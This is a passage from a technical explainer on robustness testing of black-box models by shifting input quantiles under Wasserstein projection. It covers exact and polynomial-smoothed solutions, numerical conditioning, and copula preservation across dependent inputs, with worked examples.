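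Quantiles also let the tester change one part of a distribution. A higher mean income could come from a small raise for everyone or a huge one for a few people, but a higher 95% quantile means that the cutoff for the top 5% of incomes has risen.

### What the constraint requires

Suppose the tester wants the quantile at level $\alpha$ to take the value $b$. A level can have more than one quantile, as level 0.6 did for the five heart rates. The quantile function $F_Q^{\leftarrow}$ returns the smallest of them, and a second version returns the largest:

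$$F_Q^{\rightarrow}(\alpha)=\inf\{t : F_Q(t)>\alpha\}.$$

The two are often called the left and right quantile functions. Il Idrissi and colleagues consider it arbitrary to require that the smallest quantile equal $b$, so they require only that $b$ be one of the quantiles:

$$F_Q^{\leftarrow}(\alpha)\le b\le F_Q^{\rightarrow}(\alpha).$$

In other words, at most a share $\alpha$ of the perturbed distribution lies below $b$, and at least a share $\alpha$ lies at or below $b$.

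The order of these inequalities matters when implementing the method. The formal definition (Definition 2 in the 2022 preprint, Definition 3 in the 2024 article) has the correct order, but both versions reverse it in the formula just before the definition and in the lemma on intensity. A conference poster by Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2022), *Robustness assessment of black-box models*, shows both orders on one page. Since the left quantile can never exceed the right one, the reversed order would force both to equal $b$, and for a continuous input no closest distribution would then exist.

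A tester can impose several quantile constraints at once, as long as they don't contradict each other. For levels $\alpha_1<\dots<\alpha_K$, the new values must satisfy $b_1\le\dots\le b_K$. For example, a tester can't lower the median wage to 1,800 dollars while holding the 45% quantile at 1,875. When the values are in order, at least one distribution meets all the constraints, because a nondecreasing curve through the points $(\alpha_i,b_i)$ is the quantile function of such a distribution.

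### The intensity scale

Testers usually want a series of shifts, so Il Idrissi and colleagues index them by an intensity $\theta$ between −1 and 1. For a quantile shift, the tester chooses the lowest and highest values to try, $\eta_0$ and $\eta_1$, on either side of the current quantile $p_\alpha$. The new value is

$$b(\theta)=\begin{cases}p_\alpha+\theta\,(p_\alpha-\eta_0) & \text{if }\theta\le 0,\\ p_\alpha+\theta\,(\eta_1-p_\alpha) & \text{if }\theta\ge 0.\end{cases}$$

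In the wage example, the expected fall in the median from 2,000 dollars to 1,800 has an intensity of −0.5 if the tester explores medians from 1,600 to 2,400. If the range starts at 1,000, the same fall has an intensity of only −0.2. The tester chooses the end points of this range, whereas the data determine them on the similar scale that Monteiro and Loubes use for means. Comparing two inputs at the same intensity is therefore only as fair as the tester's choice of ranges for them.

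A domain dilatation changes the lowest and highest possible values of an input while keeping their midpoint. If the input runs from $\omega_0$ to $\omega_1$, and the tester chooses a maximum stretch $\eta>1$, the new end points are

$$\frac{\omega_0+\omega_1}{2}\pm\kappa(\theta)\,\frac{\omega_1-\omega_0}{2},\qquad \kappa(\theta)=\begin{cases}1+\theta\,(1-1/\eta) & \text{if }\theta\le 0,\\ 1+\theta\,(\eta-1) & \text{if }\theta\ge 0.\end{cases}$$

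With $\eta=2$, the width doubles at intensity 1 and halves at intensity −1. The riverbed coefficient from the flood model, which runs from 20 to 50, would range from 5 to 65 at intensity 1 and from 27.5 to 42.5 at intensity −1. A dilatation constrains the quantiles at levels 0 and 1.

### The exact solution

If an input is uniform between 0 and 10 and the tester wants to raise its median from 5 to 6, at least half of the probability must lie at 6 or above. The original distribution has 40% there, so another 10% has to move up. The projection moves probability as short a distance as possible, so it takes the 10% closest to 6, which lies between 5 and 6, puts it at exactly 6, and changes nothing else.

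In general, let $\beta=F_P(b)$ be the share of the original distribution at or below the new value. For one constraint, the projection has the quantile function

$$F_Q^{\leftarrow}(a)=\begin{cases}b & \text{if }\min(\alpha,\beta)<a\le\max(\alpha,\beta),\\ F_P^{\leftarrow}(a) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The quantile function is flat at $b$ between levels $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and it is unchanged everywhere else.

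The proof compares quantile functions one level at a time. For an upward shift, let $L$ be the quantile function of any distribution that meets the constraint. Because $L$ never decreases, it must be at least $b$ at every level above $\alpha$. The original quantile function is at most $b$ between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so at each level $a$ in this range the gap between the two functions is at least $b-F_P^{\leftarrow}(a)$, and $L(a)=b$ achieves this minimum. At all other levels the original value is already allowed, so the gap can be zero. Together, these choices give a non-decreasing function, which must be the closest one because $W_2^2$ averages the squared gaps over all levels. The argument for a downward shift is the same with the directions reversed.

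In the uniform example, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.6$, so

$$W_2^2=\int_{0.5}^{0.6}(6-10a)^2\,da=\frac{1}{30},\qquad W_2\approx 0.183.$$

One tenth of the probability is at 6, none remains between 5 and 6, and the mean rises by only 0.05. Adding 1 to every value also makes the median 6, but it moves the distribution a distance of 1, more than five times as far.

| Original value | After moving the median to 6 | After raising the mean by 1 |
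|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 5.2 | 6 | 6.2 |
| 5.8 | 6 | 6.8 |
| 7 | 7 | 8 |

Doubling a mean shift doubles the distance, but equal steps in the intensity of a quantile shift increase the distance by unequal amounts. Moving the median of the uniform input to 7 instead of 6 nearly triples the distance, from 0.183 to 0.516, because more of the probability moves and it moves further.

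In the wage example, suppose 8% of workers have wages spread evenly between 1,800 and 2,000 dollars. The projection cuts these workers' wages to 1,800 dollars. Everyone else keeps their wage, and the mean falls by just 8 dollars.

### Several constraints at once

Il Idrissi and colleagues prove the general result as Proposition 2 of the preprint, which became Proposition 1 in the published article. With $\beta_i=F_P(b_i)$ (the published statement uses $\beta_i$ without defining it), they set

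$$c_1=\min(\beta_1,\alpha_1),\qquad c_i=\min\bigl[\max(\alpha_{i-1},\beta_i),\,\alpha_i\bigr]\ \text{ for } i\ge 2,$$

$$d_K=\max(\beta_K,\alpha_K),\qquad d_i=\max\bigl[\min(\beta_i,\alpha_{i+1}),\,\alpha_i\bigr]\ \text{ for } i\le K-1.$$

The projection's quantile function equals $b_i$ at levels between $c_i$ and $d_i$ and keeps its original value at all others.

An easier way to compute the same result is to replace each original value that lies outside its allowed interval with the nearer end point. At levels between $\alpha_i$ and $\alpha_{i+1}$, the allowed interval runs from $b_i$ to $b_{i+1}$. Below the first constrained level there is only an upper limit, and above the last there is only a lower one.

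Suppose the tester raises the median of the uniform input from 5 to 6 and its 55% quantile from 5.5 to 7. Values between 5 and 5.5 move to 6, and those between 5.5 and 7 move to 7. The resulting distribution has 5% of its probability at 6 and 15% at 7, and none between 5 and 6 or between 6 and 7.

For a continuous input, constraining other quantiles to stay in place has no effect on the exact solution. A quantile outside the stretch that the shift affects stays in place anyway, and holding one inside that stretch would contradict the shift. These constraints are useful when the tester smooths the solution with polynomials, which spread the change over a wider part of the distribution. Il Idrissi and colleagues smooth the solution because they consider the empty stretch a significant drawback, since a tester can't learn how the model behaves on values that the perturbed distribution never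 produces.

### Why software may still report the old median

After the shift, a program may still return 5 as the median of the uniform input. Half of the perturbed distribution lies at or below 5 and the other half lies at or above 6, so every number from 5 to 6 is a median. The usual convention is to take the smallest.

Requiring the smallest median to be 6 would not help, because no closest distribution would then exist. Pesenti (2021), in *Reverse Sensitivity Analysis for Risk Modelling*, gives the same flat solution for a single quantile but treats the left and right quantiles separately. For an upward shift, a closest distribution exists if the right quantile must equal the new value, but not if the left one must. In the uniform example, 6 is the smallest median only if less than half of the probability remains at or below 5, so the flat part must start below level 0.5. Starting it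 at 0.499 gives a distance of 0.1853, compared with 0.1826 for the projection. Moving the start closer to 0.5 always reduces the distance, so none of these distributions is the closest. For a downward shift, the roles of the left and right quantiles swap.

The median reported for a dataset depends on the software's convention. Take 1,000 evenly spaced values from 0.005 to 9.995. Moving the median to 6 sends the 501st to 600th values to 6, so the two middle values become 4.995 and 6. NumPy, a numerical library for Python, lists nine standard methods for computing quantiles, and its default interpolates, giving a median of about 5.5. According to R Documentation's *quantile*, R's type 1 inverts the empirical distribution function, which here gives 4.995. The data meet the constraint even though neither method gives 6. A tester who wants every method to give 6 can also move the 500th value,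 which raises the distance only from about 0.183 to 0.185.

Pesenti suggests instead constraining the average of the quantiles over a range of levels, so that a unique closest distribution exists. In the uniform example, requiring the quantiles between levels 0.45 and 0.55 to average 6 gives a distribution whose only median is about 6.09. This is a larger change, at a distance of about 0.33.

Ties can cause a more serious discrepancy, because the exact solution may need to split an atom. Suppose 40% of patients have paid nothing, another 5% have paid up to 50 dollars, and the tester raises the 30% quantile from 0 to 50. The projection leaves 30% of patients at zero and moves the other 10% from zero to 50. But the transport map $F_Q^{\leftarrow}(F_P(x))$ sends equal values to the same point, so it moves everyone who paid nothing to 50. This meets the constraint but changes the data much more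 than necessary. Moving a randomly chosen quarter of the zero payments to 50 avoids the problem.

A downward shift can fail in the opposite way. If the tester lowers the median of the five heart rates from 78 to 74, the projection sends half of the middle patient's probability to 74 and leaves the other half at 78. The map can't split a patient, and its convention is to move no one in this case, so the median stays at 78. To lower the median to 74, the tester has to move all of the middle patient's probability there.

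### The mildest case

It follows from the proof that, at every level, the projection moves the quantile no further than any other distribution with the required quantile does. So the same distribution would be closest if the tester averaged absolute gaps instead of squared ones.

A model that passes this test has therefore passed the easiest version of it. Suppose a model raises an alert when the uniform input exceeds 8. After the median moves to 6, the alert rate is still 20%, because nothing near 8 has changed. If every value rises by 1 instead, the median is also 6, but the alert rate is 30%. In the wage example, 92% of workers in the perturbed population have lost nothing. If the macroeconomic model gives stable results on that population, the economists have learned little about a recession that cuts most wages.

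A failed test also needs careful interpretation, because the distribution that moves the values least does not necessarily change the model's output least. For example, a model that flags inputs between 5.9 and 6.1 would flag 2% of the original distribution but 11% of the projection, because the projection puts 10% of the probability at exactly 6. If every value had risen by 1 instead, the model would still flag 2%. An atom like the one at 6 is realistic only if something in the world would produce it, such as a wage floor or a price cap.

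For a harsher test, the tester has to specify more of the expected change, for example by constraining more quantiles. Raising the 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% quantiles of the uniform input by 1 each gives a distance of about 0.41, but it also concentrates the entire upper half of the distribution at five points, from 6 to 10.

Raising the average of a tail avoids this clustering. Pesenti's results cover expected shortfall, the mean of the values above a chosen quantile. If the tester raises the mean of the upper half by 1, the closest distribution adds 1 to every value in the upper half and leaves the lower half unchanged. Its distance from the original is about 0.71. As with the quantile projection, 6 is one of its medians, but it raises the alert rate at a threshold of 8 from 20% to 30%.

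### Widening and narrowing a range

For a domain dilatation, the closest distribution is the original itself, at a distance of zero. The quantiles at level 0 are all the numbers with no probability below them, and those at level 1 are all the numbers with no probability above them. If an input runs from 20 to 50, then 5 is already a quantile at level 0 and 65 is already one at level 1, so the original distribution meets the constraint for a range of 5 to 65.

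Widening a range therefore has no effect in the exact solution. A tester who plots the model's output against intensity may see a flat line at every positive value and mistake it for robustness, even though the inputs have not changed.

In their river example, Il Idrissi and colleagues write the constraint more strictly, with 5 and 65 as the actual ends of the distribution. But then no closest distribution exists, because the probability near the new ends can be as small as one likes. Moving one millionth of the probability from 20 to 5 changes the distribution by a distance of only 0.015, and moving a billionth changes it by even less. Widening the range has a real effect in their study because the polynomial smoothing forces the quantile function to run continuously to both new end points.

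Narrowing a range does change the distribution, because all the probability outside the new limits moves to the nearest limit. If the tester halves the range of the uniform input, from 0–10 to 2.5–7.5, a quarter of the probability collects at each new limit and the middle half stays where it was. The distance is about 1.02. Narrowing the range this way is a good model of a sensor that reports its limit for any value beyond it, but a poor model of a population that has become more alike, where the values in the middle would also move closer together.

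Someone who expects a wider range to matter can specify how much probability to move to the new values. For example, requiring the 5% quantile of the uniform input to be −2 and the 95% quantile to be 12 moves 5% of the probability to each of these points. They can also constrain the variance while holding the mean fixed, which stretches the whole distribution about its centre and leaves no gaps or atoms.

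## Making the perturbed distribution smooth

The exact solution to a quantile shift leaves an atom at the new value and a gap next to it. Il Idrissi and colleagues remove both by fitting a smooth curve to the quantile function. The resulting distribution is further from the original, and its shape depends partly on the kind of curve the tester chooses.

### Why gaps and atoms are a problem

Suppose a model makes errors only on inputs between 5.2 and 5.8. When the median of the uniform input rises from 5 to 6, the share of inputs in that range falls from 6% to 0%. The model therefore appears to improve, even though the shift raises values through that range.

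The atom causes a different problem, because 10% of the inputs now equal exactly 6. A rule that raises an alert at "6 or more" fires for 50% of all inputs, but a rule that raises one at "more than 6" fires for 40%. On the original distribution, both rules fire for 40%. The test result therefore depends on whether the code includes 6 in the alert range, which made no difference before.

### A continuous curve through the constraints

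A gap in a distribution appears as a jump in its quantile function and an atom appears as a flat stretch, so a continuous quantile function that always rises has neither. Il Idrissi and colleagues build such a function from polynomials, one for each interval between neighbouring constrained levels. Each polynomial passes through the required values at both ends, never decreases, and stays as close as possible to the original quantile function.

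Polynomials are bounded on an interval, so the tester must also fix the input's lowest and highest values, as constraints at quantile levels 0 and 1. A smooth fit can extend beyond the data if its ends aren't fixed. *Shape-constrained density estimation with Wasserstein projection* (Matsuda and Wong, 2026) gives an example with half the probability at −1 and half at 1. In Wasserstein distance, the closest log-concave distribution (one whose density has a concave logarithm) is uniform from −1.5 to 1.5.

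Il Idrissi and colleagues do not require the slope to be strictly positive, because the set of polynomials that meet this condition is not closed and might contain no closest member. Allowing zero slope has little effect, because a non-constant polynomial can have zero slope only at isolated points. A non-decreasing piece between two different values is therefore strictly increasing, so different levels get different values and the smoothing creates no new ties.

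### Fitting one piece

Take an interval of levels from $t_0$ to $t_1$, with required values $z_0$ and $z_1$ at its ends. The task is to find the polynomial $S(a)=s_0+s_1a+\dots+s_pa^p$ that minimises

$$\int_{t_0}^{t_1}\bigl(S(a)-F_P^{\leftarrow}(a)\bigr)^2da$$

subject to $S(t_0)=z_0$, $S(t_1)=z_1$ and $S'(a)\ge 0$ on the whole interval.

Expanding the square turns the integral into $s^\top Ms-2s^\top r$ plus a constant, where $s$ is the list of coefficients. With indices that start at 0, the moment matrix and moment vector are

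$$M_{ij}=\int_{t_0}^{t_1}a^{i+j}\,da,\qquad r_i=\int_{t_0}^{t_1}a^i\,F_P^{\leftarrow}(a)\,da.$$

$M$ depends only on the interval and the degree, while $r$ contains everything the fit uses from the data. For a dataset of $n$ values sorted as $x_{(1)}\le\dots\le x_{(n)}$, the quantile function equals $x_{(j)}$ between levels $(j-1)/n$ and $j/n$, so over the full range

$$r_i=\frac{1}{i+1}\sum_{j=1}^n x_{(j)}\left[\left(\frac{j}{n}\right)^{i+1}-\left(\frac{j-1}{n}\right)^{i+1}\right].$$

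On a shorter interval, the first and last terms cover only the parts of their steps that lie inside the interval. The formula in the preprint by Il Idrissi and colleagues is off by one position. Over the full range, it gives the largest value no weight and includes an $x_{(0)}$ that doesn't exist.

The slope condition is harder, since it applies at infinitely many levels. A computer can handle it through sums of squares. A polynomial that equals a sum of squared polynomials can't be negative anywhere, and a classical theorem extends this to an interval. If $S'$ has even degree, it is non-negative between $t_0$ and $t_1$ exactly when

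$$S'(a)=Z(a)+(a-t_0)(t_1-a)\,W(a),$$

and if it has odd degree, exactly when

$$S'(a)=(a-t_0)\,Z(a)+(t_1-a)\,W(a),$$

where $Z$ and $W$ are sums of squares whose degrees are low enough that neither term exceeds the degree of $S'$. It is easy to see that these expressions are non-negative on the interval, because $a-t_0$ and $t_1-a$ are. The theorem adds that every non-negative $S'$ has such a form, so the condition excludes no valid curve.

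The last step is to write each sum of squares with a matrix. $Z$, which has degree $2m$, is a sum of squares exactly when $Z(a)=v^\top\Gamma v$, where $v=(1,a,\dots,a^m)$ and $\Gamma$ is a symmetric positive semidefinite matrix (one with no negative eigenvalues). $\Gamma$ has $m+1$ rows and columns, although the theorem in the preprint gives one fewer. The coefficient of $a^k$ in $Z$ is the sum of the entries $\Gamma_{ij}$ with $i+j=k$. The coefficients of $S$ other than the constant term are therefore linear in the entries of two positive semidefinite matrices. The end values fix the constant term.

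Such matrices form a closed convex set and the objective is strictly convex, so each piece has exactly one solution. The solver must handle semidefinite constraints, which ordinary quadratic-programming routines do not. Neighbouring pieces share the required value where they meet, so the tester can solve the pieces separately, even in parallel, and then join them.

### The uniform example with low degrees

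Fixing the ends of the uniform input at 0 and 10 and its median at 6 gives two pieces, which meet at level $a=1/2$. For convenience, we rescale each interval of levels to run from 0 to 1, using $u=2a$ in the lower half and $u=2a-1$ in the upper half.

In the lower half the original quantile function is $5u$. For a quadratic,

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&\tfrac12&\tfrac13\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac13&\tfrac14\\ \tfrac13&\tfrac14&\tfrac15\end{pmatrix},\qquad r=\left(\tfrac52,\tfrac53,\tfrac54\right).$$

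The end values require $s_0=0$ and $s_1+s_2=6$, and the best fit is $3.5u+2.5u^2$. Its slope, $3.5+5u=8.5u+3.5(1-u)$, has the form the theorem requires for odd degree, with constants $Z=8.5$ and $W=3.5$. For a quadratic, the condition is that the slopes at both ends are non-negative. On the upper half, the best fit is $6+1.5u+2.5u^2$.

With cubics the slope condition starts to matter. Without it, the best cubic for the upper half would begin at 6 with a slope of −2 and dip to 5.92 before rising, so it wouldn't be a quantile function. One could repair the dip afterwards by projecting the curve onto the non-decreasing functions. But as *Portfolio Optimisation within a Wasserstein Ball* (2020) points out, that projection is constant on some intervals and equals the original function elsewhere, so it would bring back an atom. Imposing the condition during the fit gives $6+7.5u^2-3.5u^3$, whose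 slope is

$$15u-10.5u^2=4.5u^2+u(1-u)\cdot 15.$$

Here $Z=4.5u^2$ is a square and $W=15$. The slope is negative for $u$ below 0 or above about 1.43, but the curve only has to rise between 0 and 1.

| Distribution | $W_2$ from the original | Inputs strictly between 5 and 6 | Inputs above 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10% | 20% |
| Straight lines | 0.577 | 8.3% | 25% |
| Quadratics | 0.354 | 6.1% | 17.8% |
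| Cubics | 0.274 | 4.6% | 19.5% |
| Exact solution | 0.183 | 0% | 20% |

All the perturbed distributions have a median of 6, but a model that raises an alert above 8 would seem to give more alerts after the straight-line shift and fewer after the quadratic one. The quadratics lower every value between 0 and 3 and between 7 and 10 by up to 0.225, so 8.5, for example, becomes 8.275. This lowers 60% of the inputs, although the test was meant to raise the median. A quadratic can't follow the original line and then leave it abruptly near the median, so the best fit falls below the line farther from the median.

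The gap and the atom also return gradually as the degree rises. A distribution's density at any value is 1 divided by the slope of its quantile function where the function reaches that value. The original density is 0.1 everywhere. With straight lines, the perturbed density is 0.083 just below 6 and 0.125 just above. With quadratics, it is 0.059 just below and 0.333 just above. The upper cubic starts with zero slope, so the density is infinite at 6, although no single value has positive probability.

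### Solving time and numerical accuracy

Il Idrissi and colleagues solve each piece using CVXR, an R package for convex optimisation, and the SCS solver. To time one piece, they fitted polynomials of degrees 2 to 50 with a random interval and random end values, and repeated the experiment 150 times. The mean time grew roughly in proportion to the degree, but individual times varied more at high degrees. In what they call limited testing, degrees up to 7 were often enough for a good approximation, and the error soon stopped falling. They still used degrees up to 9 for a model of fire extinguishers and up to 12 for the river model.

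High degrees can cause numerical errors when the polynomial is written as a sum of powers. On levels from 0 to 1, the curves $a^8$ and $a^9$ have almost the same shape, so very different coefficients can give nearly the same polynomial. For degree 9, $M$ is the 10 by 10 Hilbert matrix, and its condition number (the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest) is about $1.6\times10^{13}$. The condition number limits how much a small relative error in $r$ can grow in the coefficients. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so in the worst case only about three digits of the coefficients would be correct. These errors partly cancel when the computer evaluates the curve, so the fit may still be good, but the tester should check it.

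Short intervals make the conditioning much worse. For a quadratic, the condition number is 524 on levels 0 to 1 but about $10^8$ on levels 0.55 to 0.6, because $1$, $a$ and $a^2$ barely differ in shape over such a short interval. The fire-extinguisher test has ten intervals of width 0.05, and the published algorithm computes $M$ directly on each one.

Il Idrissi and colleagues rescale the input's values to between −1 and 1, which they say improves numerical stability. This avoids very large or very small numbers in $r$, but it leaves $M$ unchanged, because $M$ depends on the levels, not the values. Rescaling each interval of levels to $[0, 1]$ removes the penalty for short intervals.

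Changing the basis removes most of the remaining ill-conditioning. The Legendre polynomials on $[0,1]$ begin $1$, $2u-1$, $6u^2-6u+1$, and the integral of the product of any two different ones is zero. Writing $S$ as a combination of them makes $M$ diagonal, with entries 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on. The condition number for degree 9 falls to 19, or to 1 if each polynomial is also scaled to unit length. In exact arithmetic, the best curve stays the same. The slope condition needs the same change, because writing $Z$ and $W$ in powers of $u$ would bring back some of the ill-conditioning.

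Solvers satisfy constraints only up to a tolerance, so with any basis it helps to check the finished curve's values at the constrained levels and its slope on a fine grid.

### Choosing the degree and the knots

Raising the degree never increases the distance from the original, because every quadratic is also a cubic with a zero leading coefficient. With the ends fixed at the original range, the distance falls towards that of the exact solution as the degree rises. This is because one can approximate the exact quantile function by a continuous one and then approximate each piece of that by Bernstein polynomials, which keep the end values and are non-decreasing if the function is. A very high degree therefore recreates the near-gap and near-atom that the smoothing was meant to remove.

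This makes it hard to choose the degree by goodness of fit. Il Idrissi and colleagues inspected the solutions and checked that higher degrees barely changed the approximation error, though they call their degrees arbitrary. They suggest using prior knowledge of how smooth the quantile function should be, statistical tests, or a criterion like AIC or BIC, which balance quality of fit against the number of parameters. In 2022 slides, they list the choice of degree as a question for future work.

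Prior knowledge seems the most promising of these. A test or a criterion such as AIC can show how well a curve describes the original data, but there are no data from the perturbed population. The choice depends on how abruptly the real change would affect the input. The exact solution may suit a new wage floor, but not a gradual rise in wages.

The points where pieces meet, called knots, matter as much as the degree. Suppose the tester also holds the 40% quantile of the uniform input at 4 and the 70% quantile at 7. These constraints don't change the exact solution. But with straight lines, they confine the change to values between 4 and 7, leave the share of inputs above 8 at 20%, and reduce the distance from 0.577 to 0.316, which is smaller than the distance for quadratics without the extra knots. Adding a constraint can reduce the distance here because each new knot also adds a new polynomial,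 whereas in the exact problem it can never do so.

In the fire-extinguisher test, Il Idrissi and colleagues shift the 80% quantile of the airflow, fix both ends, and hold 11 quantiles in place, from the 10% to the 60% quantile in steps of 5 points. This gives 13 pieces, and the shift changes only the last two. In the other 11, polynomials still replace the data, so the perturbed distribution can differ slightly from the original even at intensity 0. The effect of a shift is therefore best measured against the smoothed distribution at intensity 0. Smoothing causes any noticeable difference between the model's output at intensity 0 and its output on the raw data.

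Smoothing also removes atoms that belong in the data. If 40% of patients have paid nothing, a rising polynomial that covers those levels gives most of them small positive or negative payments. The tester can avoid this by placing knots at levels 0 and 0.4, both with the value 0, so that the piece between them is constant. Smoothing makes little sense for an input with only a few possible values, such as the number of previous admissions.

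### Widening a range

The choice of polynomial degree matters most when the tester widens a range, because the exact solution then doesn't move. Suppose the range of the uniform input doubles from [0, 10] to [−5, 15], with no other constraints. A single polynomial then covers all levels.

| Degree | $W_2$ from the original | Inputs outside the old range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 2.89 | 50% |
| 3 or 4 | 1.58 | 23% |
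| 5 | 1.09 | 13% |

An even degree brings no improvement because the problem is symmetric about the midpoint. As the degree rises further, both columns fall towards zero. So when the range doubles, the model can receive inputs outside the old range half the time or almost never.

The same applies to the riverbed coefficient in the river model. Its new limits come from a judgement about riverbeds, but the probability of a coefficient below the old minimum of 20 depends on the polynomial's degree, which is 12. The degree affects the share of extreme outputs more than it affects the most extreme output, since the curve must reach both new limits whatever the degree. Someone who knows roughly how common riverbeds with coefficients below 20 are can state that as a quantile constraint, which makes the result depend less on the choice of polynomial.

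### Other ways to smooth

Il Idrissi and colleagues note that their curve is continuous but may have kinks at the knots. In the uniform example with quadratics, the slope with respect to the level drops from 17 to 3 at the median, so the density jumps there. They suggest monotone splines, which also require the slopes of neighbouring pieces to match. The pieces then depend on one another, so the tester can no longer solve them separately. *BsplineQuantReg*, by Abbes, provides an R package that fits cubic splines under monotonicity constraints for a similar problem, quantile regression.

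Matching the slopes can change the test substantially. If the two quadratics in the uniform example must have the same slope at the median, the best curve is a single quadratic, $10a+4a(1-a)$. Its distance from the original is 0.730, more than twice that of the quadratics with a kink. It puts 28% of inputs above 8, close to the 30% that results from adding 1 to every value. More knots would let a smooth curve stay closer to the original.

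Il Idrissi and colleagues also mention kernel methods, which would allow other families of smooth functions. They note that simpler ways of writing a non-negative polynomial could make the problem faster to solve, but they kept sums of squares because these extend to polynomials in several variables, which they hope to use to perturb several inputs jointly.

A tester could instead limit the density directly. Matsuda and Wong show that if the slope of the quantile function stays between $1/M$ and $1/m$ (where $M$ is now a number), the density stays between $m$ and $M$ wherever the distribution has any probability. The lower limit on the density rules out gaps, and the upper limit rules out atoms. The quantile functions that meet these limits form a convex set, so there is still a unique closest distribution. Matsuda and Wong work on estimating densities from data, but the idea also applies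 to a quantile shift.

For the uniform input, suppose the density may at most halve or double, so that it stays between 0.05 and 0.2. The closest distribution with a median of 6 leaves everything below 4 and above 7 unchanged. It spreads 10% of the probability evenly between 4 and 6 and another 20% evenly between 6 and 7. Straight lines with the two extra knots gave the same distribution, at a distance of 0.316, but here the density limits determine where the change begins and ends. A doctor or an engineer can more easily judge whether some values might become twice as common than whether a polynomial should have degree 9 or 12.

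## Perturbing several inputs that depend on one another

When a test changes several inputs, the tester also has to decide which new values go together in a row. Suppose five people are 24, 31, 38, 47 and 60 years old and have worked for 3, 9, 8, 25 and 35 years. A tester who samples the two columns separately can pair any age with any number of years. If nobody starts work before age 16, then 8 of the 25 pairs are impossible, including a 24-year-old who has worked for 35 years.

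Engineers often sample inputs separately because they have measurements of each input but few of several inputs together. Benoumechiara, Michel and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting and modeling worst-case dependence structures between random inputs*, warn that engineers who do this can badly underestimate the risk of failure. Il Idrissi and colleagues therefore require the perturbed distribution to have the same copula as the original, meaning the same dependence between the ranks of the inputs.

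### Keeping every value at its rank

To keep the copula, the tester applies the one-input transport map to each column separately:

$$T(x_1,\dots,x_d)=\bigl(F_{Q_1}^{\leftarrow}(F_{P_1}(x_1)),\ \dots,\ F_{Q_d}^{\leftarrow}(F_{P_d}(x_d))\bigr).$$

$P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the original and perturbed distributions of input $i$. As with one input, each value moves to the quantile of $Q_i$ at its rank in $P_i$, and values from the same row stay in the same row.

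Suppose the tester raises the median age from 38 to 43 and the median number of years worked from 9 to 14. After smoothing, the perturbed quantiles at levels 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 are 25, 34, 43, 51 and 61 for age, and 4, 11, 14, 28 and 36 for years worked.

| Age | Years worked | Ranks | New age | New years worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3 | 1, 1 | 25 | 4 |
| 31 | 9 | 2, 3 | 34 | 14 |
| 38 | 8 | 3, 2 | 43 | 11 |
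| 47 | 25 | 4, 4 | 51 | 28 |
| 60 | 35 | 5, 5 | 61 | 36 |

The 31-year-old ranks third in years worked and so gets the third value in the new column, 14. Every rank stays the same. The Spearman correlation depends only on the difference between the two ranks in each row. These differences are 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0 in absolute value, so the correlation is $1-6\times 2/(5\times 24)=0.9$ both before and after the perturbation.

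This works whenever the perturbed quantile functions are strictly increasing, because a larger original value then gets a larger new value. Mean shifts always meet this condition. When Monteiro and Loubes raised education and weekly hours together, they added a constant to each column, which preserves the ordinary correlation as well as the ranks.

Shifting the values in one column still leaves the other columns unchanged, so a tester who expects age and years worked to rise together has to constrain both, as in the table.

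### Why keeping the copula costs nothing

The closest distribution is no further away when it also has to keep the copula, as long as each constraint concerns a single input.

Take any plan for moving $P$ onto $Q$, and let $X$ and $Y$ be the start and end of a randomly chosen piece of probability mass. The squared distance between two rows is the sum of the squared differences in each column. Within column $i$, the plan also moves $P_i$ onto $Q_i$, so it can't cost less than the cheapest plan for that column alone. Therefore

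$$\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|^2=\sum_{i=1}^d\mathbb{E}(X_i-Y_i)^2\ \ge\ \sum_{i=1}^d W_2^2(P_i,Q_i).$$

This holds for every plan, including the cheapest one, so $W_2^2(P,Q)$ is at least the sum on the right.

If $P$ and $Q$ share a copula, the minimum total transport cost equals the sum of the minimum costs for each input. Let $U_1,\dots,U_d$ be ranks drawn jointly from the shared copula, and let $X_i=F_{P_i}^{\leftarrow}(U_i)$ and $Y_i=F_{Q_i}^{\leftarrow}(U_i)$. Then $X$ has distribution $P$ and $Y$ has distribution $Q$, so pairing them gives a valid transport plan. This plan pairs values of equal rank in each input, which is optimal for that input, so its total cost is the sum. *A remark on the optimal transport between two probability measures* (Alfonsi and Jourdain, 2013) proves this result, which Il Idrissi and colleagues use.

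In the table, the mean squared change is 10.4 for age and 9 for years worked, so the squared distance between the two joint distributions is 19.4. If the tester instead assigned 14 years worked to the 43-year-old and 11 to the 34-year-old, each column would still contain the same values, but the squared distance would rise to 20.6.

Suppose the tester projects each column separately, and let $m_i$ be the squared distance that column $i$ has to move. Any joint distribution that meets all the constraints is at a squared distance of at least $m_1+\dots+m_d$ from the original, whatever its dependence. Combining the projected columns with the original copula gives exactly this distance, so the joint problem splits into $d$ one-dimensional problems. Il Idrissi and colleagues impose the copula as a condition to split the problem, but the condition is redundant because, by the inequality above, the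 closest joint distribution would keep the copula anyway.

The split also removes the units problem that arises with a constraint on the product of two inputs. Measuring income in thousands of dollars changes the total distance but not where any row goes.

The result depends on squaring the distance. Alfonsi and Jourdain show that pairing equal ranks does not, in general, minimize the total ordinary Euclidean distance between rows. In their preprint, Il Idrissi and colleagues write the sum for every power $p$, which is correct only if the distance between two rows is built from $p$th powers of the differences.

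*Choosing the basis to compare multivariate distributions* (Del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and colleagues, 2026) shows the converse, that the distances add up only if the two distributions have a common copula. For example, let $P$ put half its probability at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1), while $Q$ puts half at (0, 1) and half at (1, 0). Each column has the same distribution under $P$ and $Q$, so the sum is zero and comparing the columns one at a time would miss the change, even though the joint distance is 1.

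### Ties

An exact quantile shift creates an atom, which makes some ranks equal. For example, lowering the 80% quantile of years worked from 25 to 9 gives the 47-year-old the same value as the 31-year-old, and the Spearman correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.82.

In their 2022 preprint, Il Idrissi and colleagues claimed that the map preserves the copula of any dataset. In the published article, they added the condition that the perturbed quantile functions be strictly increasing. They don't impose this condition in the computation, but they report that their smoothed solutions met it in both applications.

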